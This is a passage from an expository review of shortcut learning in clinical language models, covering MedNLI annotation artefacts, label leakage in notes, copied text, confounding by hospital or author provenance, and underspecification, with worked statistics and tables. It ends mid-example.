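All three differences from one third are statistically significant, but they vary greatly in strength. Using a more general term is only a weak sign of entailment, since physicians also did it when writing neutral sentences. Denying that anything is wrong is almost enough to identify the label. The classifier's results follow the same order. Without the premise, it found 73% of the contradictions, 61% of the neutral hypotheses and 54% of the entailments.

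The patients also help explain why "normal" often appears in contradictions. Few people in intensive care have normal findings throughout, so a sentence that reports normal creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is usually false for them. A model that learned to treat "normal" as a sign of contradiction would do worse on notes from a general clinic.

Earlier studies found similar patterns in general inference datasets written by paid online workers, and medical training evidently does not prevent them. Herlihy and Rudinger suggest that busy experts have good reason to write sentences that are correct but trivial, and negating the premise is the quickest way to write a false sentence.

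### Filtering out the easy examples

Herlihy and Rudinger used a procedure called AFLite to separate the examples that such cues give away from the rest. It works in rounds:

1. Represent each example as a single vector, the average of its word vectors. The word vectors came from fastText trained on MIMIC-III notes.
2. Train 64 logistic regression classifiers, each on a different random set of 5,620 examples, and let each one label the examples left out of its own training set.
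3. Score every example by the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Take the examples that scored above 0.75 and move up to 500 of them, highest scores first, to the easy subset.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until a round removes fewer than 500 or fewer than 5,620 are left. These form the hard subset.

The fastText classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 0.63 on the full test set, 0.65 on its easy part and 0.40 on its hard part. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.37 on the hard part, so the classifier lost almost all of its advantage there.

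Some of that fall was inevitable, because AFLite keeps the examples that simple classifiers get wrong when they work from averaged word vectors, and fastText is a classifier of the same kind. The hard subset also appears to be small. The full score is an average of the easy and hard scores weighted by size, so only about a tenth of the test hypotheses, some 110 to 160, can be in the hard subset. With so few examples, 0.40 is not reliably different from 0.37. A tenth is also difficult to reconcile with the stopping rule, which should leave more than a third of the dataset.

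The hard subset is more useful for testing other models, especially those that can relate two texts to each other. FastText could not do this, and its score on the full test set dropped from 0.63 to 0.51 when Herlihy and Rudinger gave it the premise as well. Their results therefore show that MedNLI contains usable cues, but not how much a stronger model relies on them when it also has the premise. Inference stress tests such as HANS, in which matching words between the two sentences leads to wrong answers, address that question for general text.

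### Checking whether a trained model uses the cue

In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what a trained model had learned. They used abstracts of biomedical articles rather than clinical notes. The task was to decide whether an abstract describes phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group, as a relation between two named proteins.

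They fine-tuned BioBERT on this task, studied its predictions and listed surface features that might explain them. These included how often each protein was named, what share of the sentences named both, and how close together the two names and a trigger word such as "interacts" were. They then fitted a surrogate, a much simpler model, to the same data. It combined a word-count classifier with a decision tree at most four levels deep and used only the surface features and common words.

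The researchers measured how well the surrogate's answers matched a set of labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Fitted to the true labels of the test set, the surrogate reached a kappa of 0.55. Fitted to BioBERT's predictions on the same texts, it reached 0.73, and for confident predictions on a fresh sample of abstracts it reached 0.85. Surface patterns thus described the model's behaviour better than they described the correct answers, as one would expect if the model had come to depend on them.

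BioBERT's positive predictions were also much less accurate on new abstracts. On the test set, 15 of 24 (62.5%) were right, but when experts checked 30 confident positive predictions from outside the test set, only 6 were right. A shortcut would explain this drop, but so would a lower frequency of true phosphorylation relations in the new abstracts, because precision falls when true cases are rarer. The kappa values also do not prove that BioBERT used the same features as the surrogate, only that their outputs agreed. On a second dataset, about chemicals and proteins, the surrogate matched BioBERT's predictions (0.51) only slightly better than the true labels (0.48), so the method found no dominant surface pattern there.

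Elangovan and colleagues take a rule from clinical trials, where researchers establish that a study measured what it was meant to measure (internal validity) before asking whether the result applies to other patients (external validity). By the same logic, a developer whose model fails at a second hospital should rule out a shortcut in the training data before blaming the new hospital's patients or notes.

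### Drinking, smoking and false reports of drug use

Clinicians wrote the sentences in SHAC to care for patients, not to fit a label, so they lack the kind of artefacts found in MedNLI. The risk in SHAC is that drinking, smoking and drug use often occur in the same patients and are mentioned in the same few lines. In the test without worked examples described earlier, Sakib and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B first find any mention of drugs in a social history and then choose a status for it. The model falsely reported drug use more often for drinkers and for smokers. Its rate of false reports was 61.1% in notes that documented smoking and 29.8% in notes that did not.

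The study gives no group sizes, but its percentages fit a single consistent set of counts for 367 notes without drug use. These counts also allow a finer breakdown than the published one:

| Use documented in the note | Notes | False reports of drug use | After deleting alcohol mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither alcohol nor smoking | 146 | 28 (19%) | 23 (16%) |
| Smoking only | 76 | 36 (47%) | 33 (43%) |
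| Alcohol only | 59 | 33 (56%) | 24 (41%) |
| Both | 86 | 63 (73%) | 56 (65%) |
| All notes with alcohol use | 145 | 96 (66.2%) | 80 (55.2%) |
| All notes without alcohol use | 222 | 64 (28.8%) | 56 (25.2%) |

Deleting the alcohol mentions lowered the rate for notes with alcohol use by 11 points. It also removed 8 false reports from the other notes, which can mention alcohol in phrases like "denies alcohol", so the gap narrowed only from 37 to 30 points. In three other tests with models of about 70 billion parameters, the rate for notes with alcohol use fell by 10 to 14 points. The mentions therefore have an effect, but they explain only a minor part of the gap.

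Smoking explains little of the remaining gap, although 59% of the notes with alcohol use also document smoking, compared with 34% of the others. The gap between drinkers and non-drinkers is still 37 points among notes without documented smoking and 26 points among notes with it. The clearest evidence comes from the alcohol-only notes, which documented neither habit once the alcohol mentions were removed. The model still reported drug use in 41% of them, compared with 16% of the notes that had documented neither habit from the start.

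The deletion may have left traces. In SHAC's labels, the trigger for alcohol use is a single word, such as "alcohol" in Sakib and colleagues' invented example, "Patient occasionally uses alcohol." If they deleted only that word, "Patient occasionally uses" would remain, and a model could easily mistake that for drug use. References to beer, sobriety or a treatment programme might also remain.

Notes about patients who drink may also differ in other ways. Clinicians may include more details about these patients' lives, such as homelessness or past treatment, that the model associates with drugs. The negative label also covers notes in which drug use is unknown, and a model may be more likely to predict drug use in these notes when they mention other substances. Some apparent false positives may be correct, because annotators may have missed a mention of drug use, which is more likely in a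 drinker's note.

The study did not test these explanations. Deleting whole sentences about alcohol would show whether leftover fragments matter. Adding such a sentence to notes that lack one would separate the effect of the mention from the effects of other differences in drinkers' notes.

The selection of SHAC's training notes favoured patients who use several substances, but it cannot have caused the errors of a model that received no SHAC examples. Sakib and colleagues attribute the association to pretraining. Worked examples, prompt changes and fine-tuning all lowered the false positive rate for drinkers, but it remained higher than the rate for non-drinkers.

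### The gender gap among drinkers

Among notes with alcohol use, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. Sakib and colleagues interpret this difference as inappropriate use of the patient's gender. The percentages are consistent with 74 of 104 men and 22 of 41 women, and because these groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 35 percentage points. Among notes without alcohol use, the rates were similar, at 28.4% for men and 29.1% for women.

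Qwen-72B showed the reverse pattern on the same notes, making errors for 60.6% of the men and 68.3% of the women. The three worked examples given to Qwen do not explain the reversal, because Llama with three examples still made more errors for men (52.9% against 36.6%). Qwen's difference could easily be due to chance. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model also made more errors for men, but it adds little independent support because it belongs to the same family and was tested on the same 145 notes.

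Even a reliable gap would not establish its cause, because the comparison is between different patients. Men who drink may have notes that describe heavier use or more contact with drugs. A swap test on these notes could determine the cause.

Gender also explains little of the difference in false positive rate between drinkers and non-drinkers. Men are the patients in 72% of the notes with alcohol use and 43% of the others. If the notes with alcohol use had the same share of men as the others, their false positive rate would fall by about 5 points.

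### Copied and templated text

Clinicians seldom write a note from scratch. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which only 18% of the text was typed, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that in 2018, in 38 of 46 specialties, more than half of the typical outpatient note was identical to the patient's previous note. Redundancy varies widely by type of note. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) estimates it at 97–98% for admission notes by resident physicians in MIMIC and 0.12% for one type of nursing report.

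Copying can create a false association because it makes one observation look like many. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's rash in an unusual phrase, colleagues copy it into 12 daily notes, and the patient dies. A program that counts words in notes then has 12 examples linking the phrase to death, all from one person. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of association, is vulnerable to this error. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* reports experiments on the notes of kidney patients in which copied text distorted both word associations and automatically extracted topics, apparently because of peculiarities of individual patients. If notes from one patient end up in both the training and test sets, learning such peculiarities will raise the model's test score.

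The study *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* examined how duplicated text in notes affects four prediction tasks from a public database of hospital records. The researchers tested two methods of removing duplicated text, which usually did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it significantly. They also added duplicates of existing notes, which turned some correct predictions into wrong ones, although a duplicate contains no new facts about the patient. Because they added the duplicates on purpose to change predictions, the result does not show how often everyday copying has the same effect.

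Cahoon and colleagues tested a tool that removes templates and keeps only the first instance of copied passages. It cut the records of 1,000 randomly chosen Stanford patients by 47.3%. Across their test groups, average F1 scores for fact extraction changed by between −0.009 and +0.004, and scores for predicting outcomes by between −0.011 and +0.018. Removing this text could therefore lower computing costs with little effect on ordinary test results, but this doesn't rule out shortcuts. A misleading phrase remains once in the record, and it would still help the models in these tests because the patients came from the same hospitals.

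### Notes that already contain the answer

Copied text comes from earlier in the patient's care, but label leakage occurs when the input contains information that exists only because the outcome has happened or someone has already decided on it. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts death whenever the ventilator was turned off in the preceding hour. The rule is accurate because families and doctors often withdraw treatment at the end of a terminal illness, but it is useless as a warning. In notes, phrases about comfort care or a family meeting cause the same problem. *From Sentiment to Signal* points out that such language follows from a decision already made and does not predict death.

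Coded hospital records provide the clearest measurement of label leakage. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only the billing codes from the same admission and reached an AUROC of 0.976. Hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, and the strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. They also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used such codes as inputs, despite explicit warnings in the databases' documentation.

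Free text is harder to clean than codes because any phrase can reveal the outcome. The admission notes used for the mortality and diagnosis predictions described earlier were made from discharge summaries. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) kept only the sections that staff would know at admission, such as the main complaint and medical history. Some of these sections still contained phrases like "patient deceased", so the researchers added a filter for direct mentions of death. Such a filter catches explicit statements, but a doctor who knows how the stay ended may also describe its beginning differently, in ways the filter would miss.

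A clinical note can reveal an event that happens after it was written. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 stays for planned spine surgery at one centre, 438 of which ended the day after the operation. They fine-tuned a BERT-type model to predict next-day discharge and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" were among the largest contributors. Notes written on the day of surgery often contained phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow", so the text still included the expected discharge date after later notes were removed.

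Whether this is a shortcut depends on who uses the prediction. A surgeon learns nothing from a model that repeats the surgeon's own plan, but a bed manager who has no time to read every note might find it useful. Cho and colleagues accept that some of the language reflects legitimate planning. Even so, the model would be extracting a decision from the notes, and its accuracy would be weak evidence that it can judge whether a patient is ready to go home.

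The study's date filter may also have introduced a cue. For patients who left the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who stayed a week could therefore still have notes from the second or third day after surgery, and a phrase like "postoperative day 2" would reveal that the patient had not gone home the next day. Using the same time window for every patient avoids this.

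Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, estimated how much a model might benefit from what a note's author learned later. They gave four language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV and asked them to choose the diagnosis from a list of 50 groups. One description combined the triage record from arrival with medical history from before the admission. Another was the history section of the discharge summary. A third was a short summary in the style of current benchmarks, which a language model had written from the discharge records. A filter rejected any of these summaries that stated the diagnosis.

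| Text the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Triage record and earlier history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Accuracy was 14 points higher with the summaries than with the arrival information, and 20 points higher with the discharge histories. Zhu and colleagues set a criterion for success in advance, repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients, and found gaps of 11 and 18 points. Rewriting the arrival information as a narrative added only 1.5 points, so writing style does not explain the difference.

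Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered every score but left the gaps as large as before. Other words carried the same information. For example, "melena" (black stools from digested blood) points to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" (intestinal gas) points to a blocked intestine.

Some of this advantage is legitimate. A patient may well have mentioned black stools on arrival, and a doctor would have asked about them. MIMIC-IV has no record of that first conversation, so the arrival description lacks information that a real doctor would have had. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The true effect could be much smaller, and these data are not enough to determine it.

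The same uncertainty applies to the admission notes that van Aken and colleagues cut from discharge summaries, since those notes include the same kind of history. The models' AUROC values of around 0.83 may be higher than they would be on notes written at admission. Comparisons between models may be less affected. Zhu and colleagues had six models request examinations before making a diagnosis. The discharge histories raised the models' accuracy by 12.5 points on average and the benchmark summaries raised it by 7.2, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on the summaries as on the arrival information.

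Trying to hide the answer can create another cue. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms in the summaries with a placeholder, the accuracy of a simple text classifier rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, because the placeholder carried information about the diagnosis. Deleting the terms did not have this effect.

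## Hospital and author as shortcuts

A model trained on one hospital's notes learns that hospital's habits, and the usual remedy is to add notes from other hospitals. This gives the model more examples and more variety, but it can also create a shortcut that no single hospital's notes contain. If drug use is more common in one hospital's notes than in another's, the model can use any wording that identifies the hospital to predict drug use. Researchers call this confounding by provenance, where provenance means a note's source, such as its hospital, department or author.

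In SHAC, current or past drug use appears in 41.1% of the sections from the University of Washington, which describe patients with chronic pain, and in 19.8% of those from MIMIC-III. According to *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, the gap probably reflects how the builders sampled the notes more than any real difference in drug use. A hospital that ran a SHAC-trained model on all its patients would therefore probably have a different rate of drug use from the training data.

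### How style predicts the label

Medical statisticians know the same problem from other settings. Age raises the risk of both chronic kidney disease and death, so part of the association between the disease and death is due to age. In pooled notes, the source takes the place of age:

text (X) ← source (Z) → label (Y).

The hospital a note comes from affects its text because hospitals differ in their abbreviations, headings and stock phrases. It also affects the label, because hospitals treat different patients and researchers select notes from them in different ways. A model can therefore learn to associate style with label without being given the hospital's name.

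Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, work out what such a model learns. They consider features of the text that the label does not influence, such as a hospital's preferred abbreviations. These features carry information about the label only through the source, so

P(Y | style) = Σ P(Y | Z = z) × P(Z = z | style),

where the sum runs over the sources. P(Z = z | style) is the probability that a note written this way comes from source z, and P(Y | Z = z) is how common the label is there.

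The experiments in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* used training sets in which 50% of the Washington sections and 20% of the MIMIC-III sections were positive for drug use. If style alone makes a note 90% likely to be from Washington, the expected rate of drug use is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. If style makes it 90% likely to be from MIMIC-III, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23, even if the clinical content is identical.

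The style matters less when the note's content is clearer. A probability of 0.47 means odds of 0.89, and 0.23 means odds of 0.30, so the Washington style roughly triples the odds of a positive label. Suppose an ambiguous remark about the patient's past doubles the odds at either hospital. The probability of drug use becomes 64% for a Washington-style note and 37% for a MIMIC-III-style note, so a model with a 50% cut-off reports drug use only in the Washington-style note. If the note plainly documents heroin use and this raises the odds a hundredfold, the probabilities are 99% and 97%, and the model reports drug use in either style.

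### When the rates change after deployment

A held-out test rewards this use of style, because Washington-style notes in the same pool really are positive more often. The model starts to fail when the rates change. Tan and colleagues define provenance shift as

P_train(Y | Z) ≠ P_test(Y | Z),

with the causal graph unchanged. In their example, one site supplies training notes that researchers picked because they were likely to mention substance use. The site then runs the model on its ordinary flow of patients, where such mentions are rarer. The model still expects the old rate and overestimates substance use there, even if nothing has changed at the other site.

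Provenance shift can occur without a new hospital, a change in how anyone writes or a change in the label's overall frequency. If the two rates in the worked example were swapped, a pool with equal numbers of notes from each hospital would still be 35% positive. But the true rate among notes in the Washington style would now be 23%, while the model's predictions would still reflect the old rate of 47%. A hospital group that monitored only the total number of positive predictions could miss the change.

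Relying on the source's base rate is always suspect when extracting facts from a note, but it can be defensible when predicting outcomes. Patients who arrive through the emergency room may well be more likely to die than those with planned admissions, and a model that infers the route of admission from a note's style is using real evidence of risk. This is still risky because the evidence depends on the current mix of patients, and a doctor reading the estimate can't tell that the model used it.

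### Measuring the shift with alpha

To test models under provenance shift, *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* describes the difference between two sources with a single ratio:

α = P(Y = 1 | MIMIC-III) / P(Y = 1 | Washington).

In the training sets, α was 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The researchers pooled all 4,405 sections of SHAC and drew 2,000 for training and 500 for testing, using no section twice. They kept the overall positive rate and the share of notes from each hospital the same in training and testing, and varied only α in the test set, from 0 to 10. After excluding combinations that needed more notes of one kind than SHAC contains, they had 1,287 settings and ran each five times with different random samples.

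The table shows the effect of this resampling when half the notes come from each hospital. The last two columns use the assumption that style identifies the hospital with 90% certainty.

| α in the test set | Positive, Washington | Positive, MIMIC-III | Positive among notes in Washington style | Positive among notes in MIMIC-III style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 6% | 58% | 12% |
| 0.4 (as in training) | 50% | 20% | 47% | 23% |
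| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 50% | 23% | 47% |
| 10 | 6% | 64% | 12% | 58% |

A model trained at α = 0.4 still uses 47% and 23% in every row. At α = 1 the style is useless for prediction, and above 1 it is misleading. Below 0.4 it is more reliable than in training, so relying on it should help.

The results followed this pattern. The researchers trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on two representations of the text and measured AUPRC. The first was a word-presence vector, which records only whether each vocabulary word occurs in the section. Without adjustment for the source, these models scored between 0.87 and 0.95, with the lowest scores at high α. The second was an embedding from Sentence-BERT, a BERT-type model that condenses a text into 384 numbers representing its meaning. Scores with this embedding also fell as α rose, from about 0.94 to 0.82. When α was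 below its training value, the unadjusted models did slightly better than models with backdoor adjustment, which corrects for the source.

A drop from 0.95 to 0.87 is modest for such an extreme change in the rates, probably because most social histories state plainly whether the patient uses drugs, and style affects only the unclear ones. Like AUROC, AUPRC ignores the size of the predicted probabilities, so it may understate the problem for a hospital that acts on them.

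Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, repeated the experiment with embeddings from Llama 2, a family of large language models. They trained on 800 SHAC sections with α at 0.33 and fitted a straight line to AUPRC against log α. A slope of zero would mean the shift had no effect. The columns show three overall rates of drug use in the data.

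| Text representation (no adjustment) | Slope at 20% positive | Slope at 48% positive | Slope at 72% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word presence | −0.016 | −0.024 | −0.016 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.035 | −0.044 | −0.028 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.012 | −0.024 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | −0.012 | −0.022 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.018 | −0.027 | −0.012 |

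Sentence-BERT was the most sensitive at every rate. Llama 2 was only slightly more stable than a list of which words occur, and its 70-billion-parameter version was no more stable than the 7-billion-parameter one. When Ding and colleagues set α to 3 in training, so that MIMIC-III had the higher rate, most of the slopes turned positive. The damage therefore comes from moving away from the training rates, not from anything peculiar to MIMIC-III notes. The researchers trained only a small classifier on fixed embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show how a large model would behave after fine-tuning.

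### Ordinary training under a reversed correlation

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of the standard BERT model and extended the test to six datasets. They call ordinary training empirical risk minimisation, meaning that it minimises only the average error on the training examples. In every dataset, they resampled the texts so that half were positive and half came from each of the two sources. They set log₁₀ α to −0.6 in training, which makes the positive rate about 80% in one source and 20% in the other. They then tested the model on sets with log₁₀ α between −1 and 1, where a value of 0.6 means the two rates are swapped.

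The measure was worst-group accuracy, which appears to mean accuracy on the source where the model does worse, because accuracy within each combination of source and label would not change with α. A model that ignored the content and always predicted the source's more common training label would score 0.80 at the training rates and 0.20 after the reversal. Random guessing would score 0.50 in both cases.

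| Dataset | Label | Source or attribute | Texts used | Worst-group accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinical notes* | | | | |
| SHAC | Drug use | Hospital | 2,162 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital | Emergency or other admission | 1,697 | 0.37 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 3,681 | 0.28 |
| *General text* | | | | |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Texts written for research or forum posts | 6,996 | 0.51 |
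| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Whether the comment mentions Black people | 8,207 | 0.51 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment or not | Fiction or other genre | 62,120 | 0.36 |

The two mortality results are worse than guessing, which means the model relied more on the admission route or the patient's sex than on signs of how ill the patient was. AUPRC shows the same problem for admission route. Averaged over the two groups, it was 0.57, slightly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Over all the notes together, it was 0.48, because the model ranked patients from one group above those from the other because of how they were admitted.

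The contrast with SHAC fits the earlier calculation. Social histories usually state drug use explicitly, whereas notes from the first 48 hours of a stay give only weak evidence about who will die, so a strong correlation with the source easily outweighs that evidence. But these figures don't describe an ordinary mortality model. Tan and colleagues created the four-to-one ratio by discarding most of the data, and hospitals are unlikely to see death rates for men and women differ by that much, let alone see the difference reverse.

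During training, accuracy at the training rates was high almost from the start, while accuracy on the reversed test set rose slowly or fell. Even using the reversed test results, which no developer would have, to choose the best saved version did not produce a satisfactory model. Stopping training early therefore does not protect against this shortcut.

### What predicts performance under shift

Accuracy at the training rates was a poor predictor of accuracy after the rates shifted. Tan and colleagues trained the model five times on each dataset, and runs that scored similarly at the training rates differed widely after the shift. Each run used a different random seed and a different sample of the data, so either could have caused the difference.

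The value of α in the test set predicted performance much better. In the three datasets that combine texts from different sources (SHAC, MIMIC-Location and HateSpeech), a linear fit to log α explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could make this fit before deployment, then estimate performance from the α of incoming notes.

Much of this regularity follows from arithmetic. Resampling changes how many positive and negative notes come from each source, but the model and the kinds of notes stay the same. If a fraction r of a source's notes are positive, accuracy at that source is

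r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀,

where a₁ is accuracy on its positive notes and a₀ accuracy on its negative ones. Suppose the model gets 90% of the positives and 60% of the negatives right at the source with the higher training rate. Its accuracy there is 84% when 80% of the notes are positive, 75% when half are, and 66% when 20% are. A developer who knows a₁ and a₀ for each source can calculate the whole line without any resampling.

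The prediction is useful, but it holds only while the notes themselves stay the same. If a hospital's patients and documentation system changed together, a₁ and a₀ would change as well. The hospital would also have to label some new notes to estimate the new α.

### Why adding a hospital can make a model worse

The clearest evidence that pooling hospitals' data can do harm comes from images. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four collections. They trained some models on one hospital's images and others on images from two, then tested all of them on both hospitals. They measured each model's lowest accuracy across four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from that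 hospital.

The difference in disease rates appears to be the cause. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one hospital's collection and 1.3% in another's. A model that has learned this difference will do better on patients with pneumonia at the first hospital and patients without it at the second. It will do worse on patients without pneumonia at the first hospital and patients with it at the second. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse. Better use of the signs of disease should not have lowered accuracy in any group. Equalising the disease rates before pooling usually helped, which also suggests that the rates were the cause.

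The harm was generally greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Extra data nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia, which was harder to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to rely on the hospital when the disease is hard to detect, the same pattern as with drug use and mortality in clinical notes.

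A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly which hospital these images came from, using the internal representations of a model trained only to detect disease. This held even for hospitals whose images the model had never seen. The same representations gave 70–80% accuracy in detecting the disease. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an image was enough to distinguish two of the collections from the other two.

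Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a more general cost. They used coded intensive-care records to predict death, and asked whether a hospital that has run out of its own data should add another hospital's. In their simplest model, the distance between the training data and the hospital's own patients is an average over the sources, weighted by size:

distance = (n₁ / n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁ / n) × d₂,

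where n₁ of the n training records come from the first source, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two sources from the target patients. A hospital that adds 4,000 outside records to 1,000 of its own gives the outside records 80% of the weight. The larger sample reduces random error, but the model now fits mostly other people's patients. Shen and colleagues note that real measures of distance do not average this neatly, and they prove a weaker version of the result. In their example, one hospital could choose among 11 others, and adding any of them did not reliably improve predictions for its own patients.

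Their argument would apply even if the disease were equally common at every hospital, because patients and practices differ in other ways. Confounding by provenance occurs only when the rates differ, and it can make a model worse at both hospitals, including the one that supplied the extra data. Neither study used clinical notes. Tan and colleagues found that their models represented texts from different sources in separate regions, so at least one condition for the same failure exists in text. But the SHAC experiments compared results across test sets, and did not compare training on one hospital with training on two. They show that pooled models rely on the source, but not how often a hospital would have done better with its own notes alone.

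### Departments, authors and templates

The same mechanism works inside a single hospital. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model learns to detect goals-of-care discussions, in which staff ask seriously ill patients what they want from treatment. Its training set might combine notes by palliative care specialists, who have these discussions often, with notes from randomly chosen emergency admissions. If the specialists later begin to screen every patient, a smaller share of their notes will contain such a discussion, but the model will still predict one from their writing style.

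*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to individual caregivers. Hospitals send patients with particular conditions to particular doctors, so a doctor's writing style becomes associated with those conditions. In the paper's causal graph, the patient's condition determines the relevant clinical information, and that information and the caregiver's style produce the note. The link between condition and caregiver can change arbitrarily between settings. An ideal model would use only the clinical information, which is sufficient to predict the condition.

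A caregiver's writing habits can be hard to separate from the patient's condition. Feder and colleagues imagine a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, and a colleague who rarely records it. The notes alone don't show whether a blood pressure reading reflects the patient or the author. A program that rewrote the colleague's notes in the first caregiver's style might add made-up high readings. Feder and colleagues therefore also use measurements and medications from the patient's record, which show the patient's condition regardless of who wrote the note.

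Templates may identify a source more reliably than personal style, because they repeat the same words exactly. A model that relies on them can also fail in a way that the definition of provenance shift does not cover. Suppose only the palliative care team uses a template with the heading "Patient priorities", and the hospital then introduces it in every department. The rate of goals-of-care discussions in each department may stay the same, but the heading no longer identifies the team that wrote the note. In the formula for P(Y | style), the error is in P(Z = z | style) instead of P(Y | Z = z), and a test that only varies α would miss it.

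Authors are also harder to study than hospitals. The experiments with α compare two sources, whereas MIMIC-III contains notes by about 3,500 healthcare professionals. Tan and colleagues point out that removing a correlation by resampling becomes much harder when a source has many categories and most of them are rare. Many authors will have written only a few notes with a given diagnosis, so a model may learn rates that are partly due to chance. Splitting the data by patient, a common precaution, does not expose reliance on these rates, because the same authors still appear in both the training and test notes. Holding out all the notes by some authors would expose it.

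There is less direct evidence that models use caregiver style as a shortcut than that they use the hospital. Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III to find clinical conditions and recognise the sections of a note, then tested them on notes from other institutions. Adding training examples that imitated other caregivers' styles improved the results on those notes, which is consistent with the original models having relied on style. But notes from another institution also differ in their patients, abbreviations and format, and the extra examples may have helped with those differences too. A swap test that changed only the author's style and kept the clinical facts would separate these effects.

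## Underspecification: why equally accurate models rely on different shortcuts

The variation between Tan and colleagues' training runs may have come partly from the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in training, but the sample of data also changed. D'Amour and colleagues changed only the seed, and their language models still relied on gender to very different degrees, although their held-out scores were nearly the same.

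D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying condition underspecification. The training data and the held-out test don't settle which of several rules the model should learn, so chance determines which one it learns. The 2022 journal version of their paper defines a pipeline as "the full procedure followed to train and validate a predictor", and counts it as underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Since validation is part of the pipeline, underspecification depends on how developers test a model as well as on how they train it. The paper covers images, genomics and a model that predicts kidney injury from coded hospital records, but its language experiments are the most relevant to clinical notes.

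### Predictive risk and the near-optimal models

Training aims for a model with low predictive risk, which is the average loss on data like the training data:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Here f is the model, P is the distribution that the training data came from, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A held-out test estimates the risk because the held-out notes also come from P.

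Usually many models come close to the lowest achievable risk, R_min. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of these near-optimal models. With a small tolerance ε, it is

F* = { f : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε }.

The models in F* can follow quite different rules, even though their risks on the hospital's notes are almost equal. A larger held-out test from the same hospital would therefore not help a developer choose among them.

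In a structural failure, every model in F* uses the spurious cue, so a model that ignored it would score worse on the held-out test. In underspecification, F* contains some models that rely on the cue and some that do not, and the training procedure does not reliably favour the models that do not. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, list poorly curated data and prediction problems that do not match the application among the already known causes of failure. Underspecification can cause failures even when neither problem is present. In principle, though, a developer can remove a shortcut caused by underspecification without losing any accuracy.

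### A two-feature example

Suppose a model predicts heart failure from two features of a note. One is a clinical finding, fluid on the lungs, and the other is the phrase "referred to heart clinic". Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model's score is

score = w × finding + (1 − w) × phrase,

and it predicts heart failure when the score exceeds 0.5. In the training notes, every patient with heart failure has both features and nobody else has either. The score is then w + (1 − w) = 1 for every case and 0 for everyone else, whatever the value of w. All weightings fit the data perfectly, so they all belong to F*.

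They come apart on patients who have only one of the features:

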